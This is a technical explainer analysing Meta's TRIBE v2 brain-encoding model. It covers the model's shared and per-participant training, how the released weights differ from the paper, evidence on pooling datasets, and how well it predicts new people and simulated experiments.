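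$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_s}=\frac{2}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_{s,t}-y_{s,t})\,h_t^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_r}=0\ \text{ for every other person } r$$

For a window in which a Courtois NeuroMod volunteer watches *Friends*, the transcript, soundtrack and video all pass through the compression layers and the transformer. That volunteer's output layer then produces the predictions. The software compares them with the volunteer's scans and corrects every part of the network that contributed.

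In a Lebel2023 window, a volunteer listens to a story without video, so the 384 numbers for video carry no information. The text and sound pass through the same compression layers and transformer as before, but the predictions come from the listener's own output layer.

| Part of the network | *Friends* window | Story window |
|---|---|---|
| Text and sound compression | corrected | corrected |
| Video compression | corrected | unchanged |
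| Transformer | corrected | corrected |
| Viewer's output layer | corrected | unchanged |
| Listener's output layer | unchanged | corrected |
| Other 23 personal layers | unchanged | unchanged |

Each window therefore improves the transformer for everyone. (The table simplifies slightly. Meta's training method, Adam, averages recent gradients, so a personal layer keeps shifting a little for some steps after its owner's last window.)

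A small example shows how one person's scan changes the prediction for another. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, and each person has one vertex. Anna's weights are 1.2 and 0.4, and Ben's are 0.8 and −0.1. The model predicts 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1.0) = 0.2 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben.

The scanner records 0.6 for Anna, so her prediction was too low. With a step size of 0.1, the correction changes her weights to 1.24 and 0.32, which raises her prediction to 0.30. The same correction also adjusts the transformer so that its *h* for this moment is closer to 0.596 and −0.968. Ben's weights haven't changed, but with the new *h* his prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

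Sharing a network helps only to the extent that people's responses are alike. If Ben's brain also responded more strongly than predicted, training on Anna's scan has improved the model's prediction for him. Otherwise it has made his prediction worse, and training on his own scans has to correct it.

Meta's software shuffles the roughly 13,700 training windows and processes them in batches of eight. One pass through the data takes about 1,700 batches, and training runs for up to 15 passes. After each pass, the software measures the encoding score on the held-out films and stories. In the paper's version, training stops once this score has failed to improve for three passes. The researchers report their results on the same held-out recordings that they use to decide when to stop, so the scores for the 25 training participants are probably slightly too high. They don't use data from the 695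 test participants for this decision.

### Modality dropout

D'Ascoli and colleagues randomly blank out the text, sound and video during training, each with a probability of 0.3, a technique they call modality dropout. This prevents the network from relying too heavily on one type of input and prepares it for silent films and podcasts. It also helps the network learn across datasets. Without it, almost every example with sound but no picture would come from Lebel2023, and the network could treat stories and sitcoms as unrelated tasks.

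When the software blanks out the picture in a *Friends* window, the target is still the scan of someone who saw and heard everything, so the network has to predict activity in the viewer's visual cortex from the soundtrack and transcript. It can do this to some extent, for example if a laugh track tends to accompany certain camera shots.

The text and sound survive while the video is blank in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7% of Courtois NeuroMod windows, or about 1,280 in each pass through the data. Lebel2023 contributes about 1,360 windows with both text and sound. So almost half of the examples with text and sound but no video, the same inputs a podcast provides, come from people who were watching television. When TRIBE v2 predicts the response to a real podcast, it may include some of the visual activity that would occur if the listener could see the scene.

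Modality dropout also wastes some of the data. Wen2017 contains only silent video, so blanking out the video leaves the network with no input. D'Ascoli and colleagues write that dropout always keeps at least one input, but for these recordings that input can be a soundtrack that doesn't exist. From nearly three in ten Wen2017 windows, the network therefore learns only what to predict without any input. The best prediction is close to zero, the average of every z-scored signal.

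### The unseen-subject layer

A personal output layer doesn't help predict a new person's brain activity, so TRIBE v2 also has the unseen-subject layer. This layer replaces the person's own in a random tenth of the training windows, a technique that d'Ascoli and colleagues call subject dropout. In those windows, the correction changes the unseen-subject layer and the shared parts, but not the person's own layer.

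The code works as the paper describes. Meta's *Source code for neuraltrain.models.common* creates one more set of output weights than there are participants, so 26 for the 25 participants. When subject dropout applies, the code replaces the participant's number with the number of the extra set.

Because the unseen-subject layer is trained on data from all the volunteers, the squared error pushes it towards their average response. It trains on about 1,370 windows in each pass, compared with about 150 for a BoldMoments volunteer's layer and almost 2,000 for a Courtois NeuroMod volunteer's. The software makes a new random selection in every pass, so after 15 passes about 79% of all windows have gone through the unseen-subject layer at least once.

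The unseen-subject layer learns from films, clips and stories, which avoids a problem with the simpler method of averaging the 25 personal layers after training. If some of the numbers in *h* respond only to pictures, the layer for someone who only heard stories never learns to use them, and its weights for those numbers stay close to their random starting values. Averaging would add this randomness to every prediction for a film.

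However, the "typical person" in TRIBE v2 is an average over several small groups, and which group influences it most depends on the stimulus. The input often indicates which study a window belongs to. Text and sound without video suggest a Lebel2023 listener, and a new scene every four seconds suggests BoldMoments. The layer therefore learns its response to podcasts mainly from the eight story listeners and, through modality dropout, the four *Friends* viewers. It learns its response to films with dialogue almost entirely from the four *Friends* viewers.

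### What the released file contains

The 25 personal output layers have

$$25 \times 2{,}048 \times 20{,}484 = 1{,}048{,}780{,}800$$

weights, or about 1.05 billion. At 32 bits per weight, a common format, they would fill 4.2 GB, and at 16 bits 2.1 GB. But the file that Meta released is only 709 MB, so it can't contain all of them in either format.

Meta probably removed the personal layers and kept only the shared parts and the unseen-subject layer. This can be checked from the size of each part. A transformer layer of width *D* has about 12*D*² weights, so eight layers of width 1,152 have about 127.4 million, plus a few small extras. The compression layers' sizes come from the list of the file's contents in *tribev2 0.0.4*, a package for running the model in the Rust programming language.

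| Part | Millions of weights |
|---|---|
| Three compression layers | 4.23 |
| Learned positions | 1.18 |
| Transformer | 127.47 |
| Expansion from 1,152 to 2,048 | 2.36 |
| One output layer | 41.97 |
| **Total** | **177.21** |

At 32 bits each, 177.21 million weights take up 708.8 MB. A converted copy of the model matches that size to within about 11 kilobytes, a difference plausibly explained by the file's table of contents. The copy's description, *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, also lists only one released subject, an "average subject".

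Meta's documentation makes it much more likely that the remaining layer is the unseen-subject layer than an average of the other 25, though the file size is consistent with either. According to Meta's *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers*, the "average subjects" setting, despite its name, uses the extra layer trained by subject dropout. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri dascoli 2026 tribe v2*, the guide to another toolkit that includes the model, also says that the model always runs in unseen-subject mode.

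Users of the released model therefore can't predict the response of a particular training participant or compare the personal layers to see how the 25 brains differ. Doing either requires retraining the model.

### Why this design suits deep datasets

During training, the network has about 1.23 billion weights, including those in its 26 output layers, and 86% of the weights are specific to individual participants. The training method stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits per number, these take up about 20 GB of the 32 GB on the GPU that Meta used.

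Training on all 695 test participants in the same way would require 29 billion weights for their output layers alone, and about 470 GB of memory. For this reason, d'Ascoli and colleagues had to use a compressed output layer when they fine-tuned the model on those participants. They don't give memory as a reason for training on deep datasets, but the design would have made training on wide ones difficult.

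Each layer would also have too little data. The average Narratives volunteer provides about 1,600 seconds of data, fewer than the layer's 2,048 weights for each point on the cortex. A design with small corrections for each person, like the one from 2023, would suit such short recordings better.

### Where the released model differs from the paper

Some of the released settings contradict the paper, and the batch size is only one of them:

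| Setting | Paper | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Windows per batch | 16 | 8 |
| Subject embedding | yes | no |
| Numbers entering each output layer | 1,152 | 2,048 |
| Width of Llama 3.2 embeddings | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Width of V-JEPA 2 embeddings | 1,280 | 1,408 |
| Normalisation after compression | yes | no |
| Early stopping | after three passes without improvement | off |

The most important difference between the paper's description and the released model is the subject embedding. The paper describes a model that adds a learned list of numbers for each person before the transformer, so the shared network can adjust its predictions to that person. It could then learn that Ben's responses are slower or that Anna pays more attention to faces. The released model lacks this step, so only its output layers can account for differences between people.

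Leaving out the subject embedding also avoids having to choose one for an unseen person, which the paper doesn't explain how to do. The step may be left over from an earlier version. In a public copy of Meta's code, switching it on would apparently cause an error because the code refers to a missing setting.

The larger output width matters less than it seems. Meta's settings call the expansion to 2,048 a "low-rank head", a name for a layer that normally reduces the number of values. Nothing happens between this layer, *U*, and the output layer except further weighted sums, so the two are equivalent to a single table:

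$$W_s(Ux_t)=(W_sU)\,x_t$$

Here *x*ₜ is the transformer's output, a vector of 1,152 numbers, and *W*ₛ*U* is a matrix with 20,484 rows and 1,152 columns. The expansion may change how training proceeds, but it doesn't widen the range of predictions the model can make. With the paper's width, the 25 personal layers could represent the same relationships using 590 million weights instead of 1.05 billion.

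The settings file turns on normalisation, but the source code skips it for a compression layer with only one step, which is the kind TRIBE v2 uses. Differences in the overall size of the embeddings therefore reach the transformer. Faster speech, for example, puts more words into each half-second, and adding up their embeddings can produce larger numbers.

Where the embedding widths differ, the paper is probably wrong, because the released weights only fit the larger sizes. The other differences suggest that the released model comes from a later or separate training run. Slightly different scores from the released model therefore wouldn't by themselves mean that the published results had failed to replicate.

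## Does pooling people and datasets improve prediction?

A shared network lets one person's scans influence the predictions for everyone else, but it could still do worse than 25 separate models. Both versions of TRIBE improved with more hours of scans from each person, and TRIBE v1 did slightly better when trained on four people together than on each alone. The TRIBE v2 paper doesn't compare a model trained on one dataset with a model trained on all four, so whether the extra datasets help is unknown.

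### More hours per person

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 with different amounts of data from each Courtois NeuroMod volunteer. The encoding score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours and did not level off. For TRIBE v1, d'Ascoli and colleagues had varied the number of recording sessions and also found that the score rose steadily without a plateau.

If the score follows a logarithm, then after *h* hours per person it is

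$$r(h) = r_1 + b\log_2 h$$

where *r*₁ is the score after one hour and *b* is the gain from each doubling. Each further gain of *b* takes twice as much scanning as the last:

| Hours per person | Extra scanning for all four people | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 to 16.8 | 34 hours | *b* |
| 16.8 to 33.6 | 67 hours | *b* |
| 33.6 to 67.2 | 134 hours | *b* |
| 67.2 to 134.4 | 269 hours | *b*, if the trend continues |
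| 134.4 to 268.8 | 538 hours | *b*, if the trend continues |

The volunteers have each spent about 67 hours in the scanner. Doubling that time twice would take another 806 hours across all the volunteers, nearly twice the 451.6 hours in Meta's whole training set. An hour added to 67 hours of recordings helps only a tenth as much as an hour added to 6.7. The paper's text doesn't give a value for *b*, which makes it hard to judge whether another doubling would be worth the expense.

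D'Ascoli and colleagues compare this curve to the scaling laws of AI models and suggest that prediction of brain activity has not yet reached its ceiling. That is a fair reading of the curve up to 67 hours, but the noise ceiling means it must flatten at some point.

The curve also doesn't show whether the model improves because it has more scans or because it has seen more varied scenes. Courtois NeuroMod volunteers saw nearly everything only once, so each extra hour of scanning also adds an hour of new material. Most of the recordings are of *Friends*, so the held-out material is probably mostly *Friends* too. More episodes may therefore help the model predict responses to another episode more than responses to an unfamiliar film.

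Stories show a similar pattern. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) cites the 2023 study by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth as evidence that language encoding models improve logarithmically with training data. It also describes a new test, in which researchers fine-tuned language models on different numbers of stories from Lebel2023. They then used these models to predict electrocorticography (ECoG), which records electrical activity through electrodes placed directly on the brain. For each electrode *e*, they modelled the improvement from *N* stories as

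$$\Delta\rho_e \approx m_e\log_2 N$$

The slope *m*ₑ was largest in areas that the models already predicted well. The ECoG recordings came from different people and a different kind of device, so the models must have learned something from the extra stories that was not specific to the original listeners or to fMRI.

### More people

The most direct test of pooling people in TRIBE comes from the first version. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v1 on all four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers together, then trained a separate model for each. They also tried removing the transformer, presumably while still training on everyone:

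| | One model per person | One model for all four |
|---|---|---|
| With transformer | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Without transformer | not reported | 0.23 |

Pooling raised the encoding score by 0.02, or about 7%. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the true gain could be from 0.01 to 0.03. The transformer made about four times as much difference as pooling.

All four volunteers watched the same episodes and films, so pooling their data gave the network four noisy recordings of the response to each scene, but no new scenes. The extra recordings make it easier to tell the shared response from the noise. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding people who watched or heard something else, as Meta did for TRIBE v2.

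The TRIBE v2 paper doesn't repeat this comparison. D'Ascoli and colleagues mention only that "even this linear model benefits from multi-subject pretraining", referring to their simpler baseline model. They give no number for the benefit in the text.

The linear baseline can benefit from training on several people because they share the first two of its three linear steps, whereas a separate weighted sum for each person would share nothing. The first step compresses the embeddings, the second combines them over time, and only the third is specific to a person. Everyone's predictions are therefore built from the same limited set of signals, so someone with noisy scans can benefit from signals that the model learned mostly from others.

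Part of the benefit might come from how the researchers trained the baseline. They trained it like TRIBE v2, without the usual penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, a separate model for each person would be especially prone to overfitting, and pooling would partly make up for it. The gain over a well-tuned traditional model could be smaller.

Research on photographs provides better evidence. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Universal Brain-Encoder, which predicts each voxel's response to a picture. Each voxel has its own list of 256 numbers, called a voxel embedding, and the rest of the network is shared across all voxels and people. An embedding can capture, for example, that a voxel responds to faces or to the left side of a picture.

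Beliy and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people in a 7-tesla scanner each looked at about 9,000 photographs that no one else saw and 1,000 that everyone saw. They trained the same network on each person's data separately and on all eight people's data together, then tested both versions on the shared photographs. Joint training improved the predictions for everyone. The median correlation across voxels rose by about 7% for the person whose brain was easiest to predict and by about 15% for the hardest.

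The architecture is the same throughout this comparison, so the gain must come from the additional data. But each person saw different photographs, so joint training also increased the number of training pictures from about 9,000 to 72,000. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more pictures.

In another experiment, Beliy and colleagues trained the network on six of the eight people and then froze the shared part. To add a new person, they only had to fit that person's voxel embeddings. Fitting these on 100 photographs worked better than training a model from scratch on all 9,000 of that person's photographs. The method also worked for people in two older datasets, although for one of them the advantage was statistically significant with 200 photographs but not with 100.

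TRIBE v2 might benefit less from pooling than the Universal Brain-Encoder does, because it has to learn more from each person's own scans. The version described in its paper fits 1,152 weights per person for each point on the cortex, while the Universal Brain-Encoder fits 256 numbers per voxel. Beliy and colleagues also tested a version of the Universal Brain-Encoder that converts each picture into one set of signals shared by everyone, which is closer to TRIBE's design. It did considerably worse than their full model.

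### Why the linear baseline doesn't test pooling

In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues mainly compare the model with the linear baseline, which they call "Deep FIR". FIR stands for finite impulse response, a standard method that gives each delay between stimulus and response its own weight. Deep FIR uses the same embeddings as TRIBE v2 and combines them over nine scans, after the usual five-second shift. TRIBE v2 predicted the held-out recordings significantly better than Deep FIR.

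This is good evidence that the transformer helps. Unlike a linear model, a transformer can weight each earlier moment according to its content. Deep FIR is also a fairer baseline than TRIBE v1 with its transformer removed. If nothing replaced the transformer in that test, the network could no longer combine information from different moments, which matters a lot because the blood response is slow.

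But if both models learn from the same 25 people, any benefit of pooling raises both scores, and the difference between them reflects only the architecture. To measure the benefit of pooling, the researchers would have to keep the architecture the same and change the training data, as they did for TRIBE v1.

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained Deep FIR both on everyone together and on each person separately, but they don't say in the text which version they used in the main comparison. If they used the separate version, the gap combines the effects of the transformer and of pooling, which can't be separated. The "several-fold" improvement in the paper's abstract has the same problem, at least where it refers to new people, because a fine-tuned TRIBE v2 is compared with linear models trained from scratch.

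### More datasets

The paper doesn't test whether combining datasets improves TRIBE v2's predictions. One could test this by training the model on Courtois NeuroMod alone, then on all four datasets, and comparing the predictions for the same held-out recordings. The published scores of TRIBE v1 and TRIBE v2 can't show this either, because they aren't directly comparable.

D'Ascoli and colleagues nevertheless credit the "variety of tasks" in the training data for TRIBE v2's ability to simulate laboratory experiments with isolated images and sentences. This is plausible because BoldMoments, for example, consists of short, unrelated clips, which are more like a series of flashed pictures than an episode of *Friends* is. But the researchers didn't run these simulations on TRIBE v1, or on a version of TRIBE v2 trained on fewer datasets, so they can't know that variety was the reason.

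The missing experiment would need fairly little compute, since Meta could reuse the embeddings and train each model in about a day. Leaving out each dataset in turn would take four more runs.

Research on vision offers some indirect evidence. Beliy and colleagues added the 7-tesla NSD recordings to two older datasets, a 3-tesla one with five people and 1,200 training pictures, and a 4-tesla one with two people and 1,750 greyscale pictures. For the 3-tesla dataset, training on all five people together worked better than an earlier type of model fitted to each person, and adding NSD improved the predictions further. Adding NSD also improved predictions for the 4-tesla dataset.

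Beliy and colleagues showed that a large, clean dataset helps small, noisy ones, which is encouraging for the smaller datasets in TRIBE v2. They did not report whether the small datasets also help the large one. For TRIBE v2, the equivalent question is whether data from silent clips and spoken stories improve predictions for people watching *Friends*.

*MOSAIC* (Lahner, Deb and colleagues, 2025) did test this direction. It combines eight datasets of responses to pictures or short videos, including BoldMoments, which Lahner also led. The datasets have 93 participants but only 77 different people, because 16 took part in two of the studies. Unlike Meta, the MOSAIC team reprocessed every dataset from the original scans with the same software. They also removed training pictures that closely resembled test pictures, because the same photograph can appear in several datasets.

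The team compared three ways of training a network to predict activity in the visual cortex:

- **A separate network for each person** was the baseline.
- **One network with a single output for everyone** did worse than the baseline for people with high-quality recordings, but better for people with few or noisy recordings.
- **One network with a separate output layer for each person**, similar to TRIBE v2, predicted brain activity best overall. It consistently beat the separate networks in the 11 participants for whom the team reports this comparison, mainly in the higher visual areas.

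This supports Meta's design, but Lahner and colleagues also trained a network of the third kind on only the eight NSD participants. It predicted those eight people better than the network trained on all 93 participants did, so pooling had made their predictions worse even though every dataset had gone through the same processing. However, the NSD-only network generalised poorly to everyone else.

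A likely reason is that the shared part of the network has to fit every participant. NSD supplies more than half of the training responses in MOSAIC and has unusually clean recordings, so adding other datasets can improve predictions for its participants only a little and may make them worse. Courtois NeuroMod similarly supplies about 60% of TRIBE v2's training hours. A model trained only on Courtois NeuroMod might therefore predict the brain responses of its four volunteers in Montreal better than TRIBE v2 does, but do worse for people who listen to stories.

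Unlike TRIBE v2, the MOSAIC networks started from random weights and had to learn how to process pictures from the brain data alone. TRIBE v2 gets its embeddings from AI models already trained on language, sound and video. It therefore needs additional datasets less, so pooling could both help and harm it less.

Pooling looks more useful when the goal is to handle a dataset that the model has never seen. Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026), in *Many Brains, One Geometry*, used the MOSAIC data to train a decoding model, which identifies the picture a person saw from their brain activity. They left out one dataset completely, trained on a growing number of the others, and tested the model on the one they had left out. They repeated this for seven datasets, and in every case the final model was more accurate than the one trained on the smallest pool:

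| Dataset left out of training | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | 92.1% |
| BoldMoments | 69.0% |
| BOLD5000 | 60.9% |
| Natural Object Dataset | 32.0% |
| THINGS | 25.3% |
| Deeprecon | 11.7% |
| Generic Object Decoding | 10.9% |

Adding datasets sometimes lowered accuracy. Khajehnejad and colleagues also point out that each addition increased both the variety and the amount of training data. The improvement might have been just as large with more data from the first dataset. Ruling this out would have required increasing the number of datasets while keeping the number of scans constant.

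Lahner and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures. For each of 93 participants, they trained one decoder on 200 pictures that looked alike and another on 200 that looked as different as possible. The decoder trained on the varied set did better for about 80% of participants. Since both sets were the same size, this is good evidence that variety itself helps, at least for decoding. Each decoder used recordings from only one person, so the result doesn't show whether combining data from different laboratories helps.

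In NSD, training on a random selection of pictures worked better than training on the most varied selection when the test used ordinary photographs. The most varied selection worked better for artificial images, such as patterns and line drawings, as long as it included no more than about half of the available pictures. In general, training data helped most when it resembled the test. By this logic, spoken stories should improve TRIBE v2's predictions for podcasts, but there is less reason to expect them to improve its predictions for silent films.

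### More people or longer recordings?

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Studies disagree about which is better, partly because they test their models on different people.

*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) supports longer recordings by citing a 2025 study by Banville and colleagues, which found that image decoding accuracy depends mainly on the amount of data per person and much less on the number of people. Consistent with this, the 2026 paper also found that one additional scanning session from the same person improved decoding. All five researchers behind the 2025 study also wrote the TRIBE v1 paper, which may help explain Meta's preference for deep datasets.

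*The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) tests how well a model can reconstruct pictures from the scans of people who were not in its training data. The researchers trained it on 10, 25, 50, 100, 150 and 209 people, with five random selections for each of the smaller groups. Performance improved with every increase, most steeply between 10 and 25 people, and the curve flattened between 150 and 209. The total amount of data grew along with the number of people, so the test can't separate their effects.

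These results are compatible. When a model predicts the brain responses of someone in its training set, that person's own recordings are the best guide to where each function lies in their brain. To predict a new person's responses, the model needs to learn which parts of the response people share, and it can't learn that from one person, however long the recording.

*Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) covers electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The study varied both the number of people and the amount of data from each, and concluded that the number of people was the main limit overall. For most models, once there were enough people, longer recordings added almost nothing. But in one dataset, ISRUC, most models gained more from additional data per person. EEG signals are very different from fMRI, so the numbers don't apply to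 TRIBE v2.

The benefit of adding people can also depend on how long each person is scanned. *Comparing and Scaling fMRI Features for Brain-Behavior Prediction* (2025) used fMRI scans to predict age, sex and cognitive ability, and varied the number of people and the number of scanning sessions together. Increasing either improved the predictions, but for sex and cognitive ability, adding people stopped helping after a certain point when each person had little scanning time. Predicting a trait differs from predicting a response to a film, but the noise in short recordings could limit both.

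TRIBE v2 has fewer people to learn from than its 25 participants suggest, because their hours are so unequal. Statisticians describe such imbalances with an effective sample size. With *h*ₛ as the hours from person *s*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s h_s\right)^2}{\sum_s h_s^2} \approx 10$$

If TRIBE v2 weights its training data by hours, individual quirks affect its prediction for a typical person about as much as they would affect an average of ten people who contributed equally. TRIBE v2 would then be at the start of the steepest part of the curve in *The Pictorial Cortex*, if that curve also applies to films and stories. It would be even lower on the curve for films with dialogue, which only the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers watched.

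Spreading the same 451.6 hours evenly over 25 people would give each of them 18 hours. On the logarithmic curve, predictions for the four volunteers in Montreal would lose the accuracy gained from almost two doublings of data. Predictions for the other 21 people would improve, and the model would have a broader basis for predicting the responses of new people. Meta couldn't do this with existing recordings, since no public dataset among the eight has 25 people with 18 hours each.

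## Predicting people who were not in the training data

Most people who use TRIBE v2 have no scans of the viewers or listeners they want to study, so they depend on its prediction for a typical person. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested that prediction on the 695 volunteers in the four wide datasets. They used the unseen-subject layer without further training and compared its output with the average recording from people who had watched or heard the same thing.

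### Comparing the model with a single scan

The main measure is the correlation between the model's prediction *ŷ* and the group average *ȳ*. A group average still contains some noise, so this correlation is hard to judge on its own. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore compared it with each volunteer's "group-predictivity", the correlation between person *i*'s recording and the average of everyone else's:

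$$R_{group}=\operatorname{corr}(\hat{y},\,\bar{y}) \qquad\qquad g_i=\operatorname{corr}(y_i,\,\bar{y}_{-i})$$

Leaving person *i* out of the average matters most in small groups. In a group of six, person *i*'s recording would otherwise make up a sixth of the average, so it would partly be correlated with itself.

In all four datasets, the model's prediction was closer to the group average than most volunteers' recordings were. The gap was largest in the Human Connectome Project, where the model's prediction had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice the median volunteer's.

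A scan of one person is a poor estimate of the group response because it also contains that person's own response and a lot of noise, neither of which is in the model's prediction. The result therefore doesn't mean that the prediction contains more information about a person's brain than a scan of that person does.

To see how large this advantage is, suppose that a share *q* of the variance in each person's signal is common to everyone and the rest is independent between people. The average of *k* people then correlates with the average of *n* others at

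$$r(k,n)=\frac{q}{\sqrt{\left(q+\frac{1-q}{k}\right)\left(q+\frac{1-q}{n}\right)}}$$

The median person correlates at about 0.2 with the average of the 175 others, which gives *q* = 0.045. Only about 4.5% of that person's signal is shared with the group. Averaging more people quickly improves the match:

| People averaged | Correlation with the average of the others |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
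| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.65 |

The model therefore estimates the group response about as well as scans of roughly five people would. That is useful to a laboratory planning an experiment, because the prediction costs almost nothing. But a study with ten volunteers would do better, and the model has plenty of room for improvement, since a perfect prediction of the shared response would correlate with the average of all 176 people at 0.94.

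On the same assumptions, the model's prediction would correlate with one person's recording at only about 0.09. If another 5% of that person's signal were specific to them and recurred whenever they watched the same clip, a second scan of them would correlate with the first at 0.095, slightly higher than the model's correlation.

These figures are calculated as if the cortex were uniform, but the shared portion is much larger in the areas that process sound and pictures than in the frontal lobe. They also depend on noise being independent between people, although viewers' breathing, which adds noise, may change at the same moments.

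The size of the group also affects the score. If *q* were 0.045 in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database too, even a perfect prediction would correlate at only 0.47 with the average response of six viewers.

### "More accurate than a real brain scan"

The paper reports that the model matched the typical response better than most people's scans did. Some news reports overstated this result. The Decoder's article opens by saying that the model often matched the typical response better than "any single person's scan", though it gives the paper's actual finding further down.

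*Meta's TRIBE v2 Predicts Brain Activity from fMRI Data* (Martin), an AI-generated news item, goes further and quotes Meta's announcement as calling the predictions "more accurate than a real brain scan". Those words aren't in Meta's blog post. They may come from Meta's post on X, since the item also mentions that post's figures of 500 hours and 700 people. Without the words "of the average response", the quotation suggests that a computer could replace a patient's scan, which nothing in the TRIBE v2 paper supports.

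### Adapting the model to a new person

To predict individuals better, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on half of each test participant's recordings, up to an hour per person. They made one training pass over these recordings and allowed every weight in the network to change. Scores rose significantly in all four datasets, to between two and four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on each person.

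The linear model is a weak baseline here. It is trained only on half of one person's recordings, which is less than 14 minutes for the average Narratives volunteer, while TRIBE v2 has already been trained on other people's scans. A fairer baseline would be a linear model that was also trained on those scans before being adapted to the new person.

Fine-tuning on so many people also creates a memory problem. In the paper's version of the model, a personal output layer has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million. For the 321 people in Narratives, that makes

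$$321 \times 1{,}152 \times 20{,}484 \approx 7.6 \text{ billion}$$

Training would need about 121 GB for these layers, far more than the 32 GB on the GPU that Meta used. D'Ascoli and colleagues got around this with low-rank factorisation, which approximates one large table of weights by multiplying smaller ones. They applied it to the unseen-subject layer, *L*:

$$L \approx U S V^{\top}$$

The product *SV*ᵀ condenses the transformer's 1,152 numbers to 128, and *U* turns those into a value for every vertex. Everyone shares *SV*ᵀ, and each person gets their own copy of *U*. The total falls to

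$$1{,}152 \times 128 + 321 \times 128 \times 20{,}484 \approx 0.84 \text{ billion}$$

or about 13 GB during training. The compression also suits short recordings, because each person now has 128 weights per vertex instead of 1,152. And since every copy of *U* starts out the same, the model first predicts a typical response for each person and then adjusts it.

Some of the improvement may not come from adapting to individual people. The memory problem arises only if the model holds the layers for many people at once, so the researchers evidently fine-tuned it on whole groups together. The shared network could then adapt to whatever the volunteers in a dataset have in common, such as the scanner, the template or the style of the stories. Each Narratives volunteer also contributes only about eight 100-second windows, which isn't much data for learning the layout of a brain.

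Swapping the output layers could show where the improvement comes from. If Ben's layer predicted Anna's recordings almost as well as her own layer did, most of the improvement would come from adapting to the dataset rather than to her. The paper doesn't report such a test.

### Simulating laboratory experiments

Neuroscientists study more than responses to films and stories, so d'Ascoli and colleagues also simulated experiments from the Individual Brain Charting dataset. These experiments locate functions in the brain, for example by comparing responses to faces with responses to other pictures. The researchers then compared the simulated brain maps with the average maps from the real volunteers.

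In the picture tests, the model's predictions matched four well-known specialisations: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters. In the language tests, the model predicted that speech would activate the language network more than other sounds. It also predicted a stronger response to sentences than to lists of words on the left side of the brain, as in real scans. For descriptions of emotional pain compared with physical pain, it predicted activity in two regions that also stand out in the real data.

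This is impressive for a model trained on films, clips and stories. But several simulations differ considerably from the original experiments:

| Comparison | Original material | What TRIBE v2 received |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, places, bodies and characters | pictures | the same pictures as one-second videos without movement |
| Speech and no speech | scenes from a short film | scenes from the Algonauts dataset |
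| Speech and natural sounds | sound clips | the sound clips, eight seconds apart |
| Emotional and physical pain | French text | English translations read by a speech synthesiser |
| Sentences and word lists, complex and simple sentences | French text | English translations read by a speech synthesiser |

The film for the second comparison wasn't available to download. Its replacement comes from the dataset that supplies most of the model's training hours, so this comparison hardly tests the model on new material. In the last two comparisons, the volunteers read French while the model received spoken English. Agreement between the maps suggests that the model captures something about meaning or grammar that doesn't depend on the language or on whether the words are read or heard, but it can't show that the model predicts brain activity during reading.

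The picture tests are closer to the originals, although TRIBE v2 never trained on videos without movement. It is unclear how the researchers made the maps for these tests, because the methods section describes subtracting the predicted responses five seconds after each picture appeared, while a figure caption describes fitting a statistical model to the whole time series. Another passage lists nine brain regions but only eight atlas labels, so one region is undefined.

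The paper reports significant correlations between the simulated and real maps across 360 areas of the cortex. Neighbouring areas tend to respond alike, so an ordinary significance test would exaggerate the evidence. The paper doesn't specify the test used. It also doesn't explain how the researchers chose these experiments from the much larger collection, so readers can't tell how often a simulation fails.

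All of these results were also known in advance. D'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using the model to screen experiments before scanning anyone, which requires accurate predictions of results nobody has yet. A convincing test would be to publish a set of predictions and then run the experiments.

### New languages

Meta announced that TRIBE v2 makes "zero-shot predictions for new subjects, languages, and tasks". The paper's abstract claims success for new stimuli, tasks and people, but doesn't mention languages.

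Le Petit Prince could have provided evidence about languages other than English, since 63 of its 112 volunteers listened in French or Chinese. However, d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three languages, so a good overall score could come mainly from the 49 English speakers. The simulated experiments don't provide this evidence either, because they used only English sentences.

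All the speech in the training data is in English, and the training settings that Meta published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, set the transcription software to English. The model could plausibly still work in other languages if its language and sound models represent them similarly to English, but Meta hasn't shown this.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) is an example of a test by language. It uses the same audiobook recordings and reports separate results for English, Chinese and French listeners. Embeddings from six language models predicted activity in the core language network in all three groups. The researchers fitted an encoding model to each listener, though, so this isn't zero-shot prediction.

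An obvious test of TRIBE v2 would be to compare its score in each language with the group-predictivity of that language's listeners. The comparison should focus on the language network, because a model could predict activity in part of the auditory cortex for any language from loudness and pauses alone.

### Independent tests of the predicted brain maps

Researchers outside Meta tested the released model in 2026. None of the five studies described here repeats the comparison with group averages, but three examine whether the model's predictions fit what neuroscientists know about particular brain areas.

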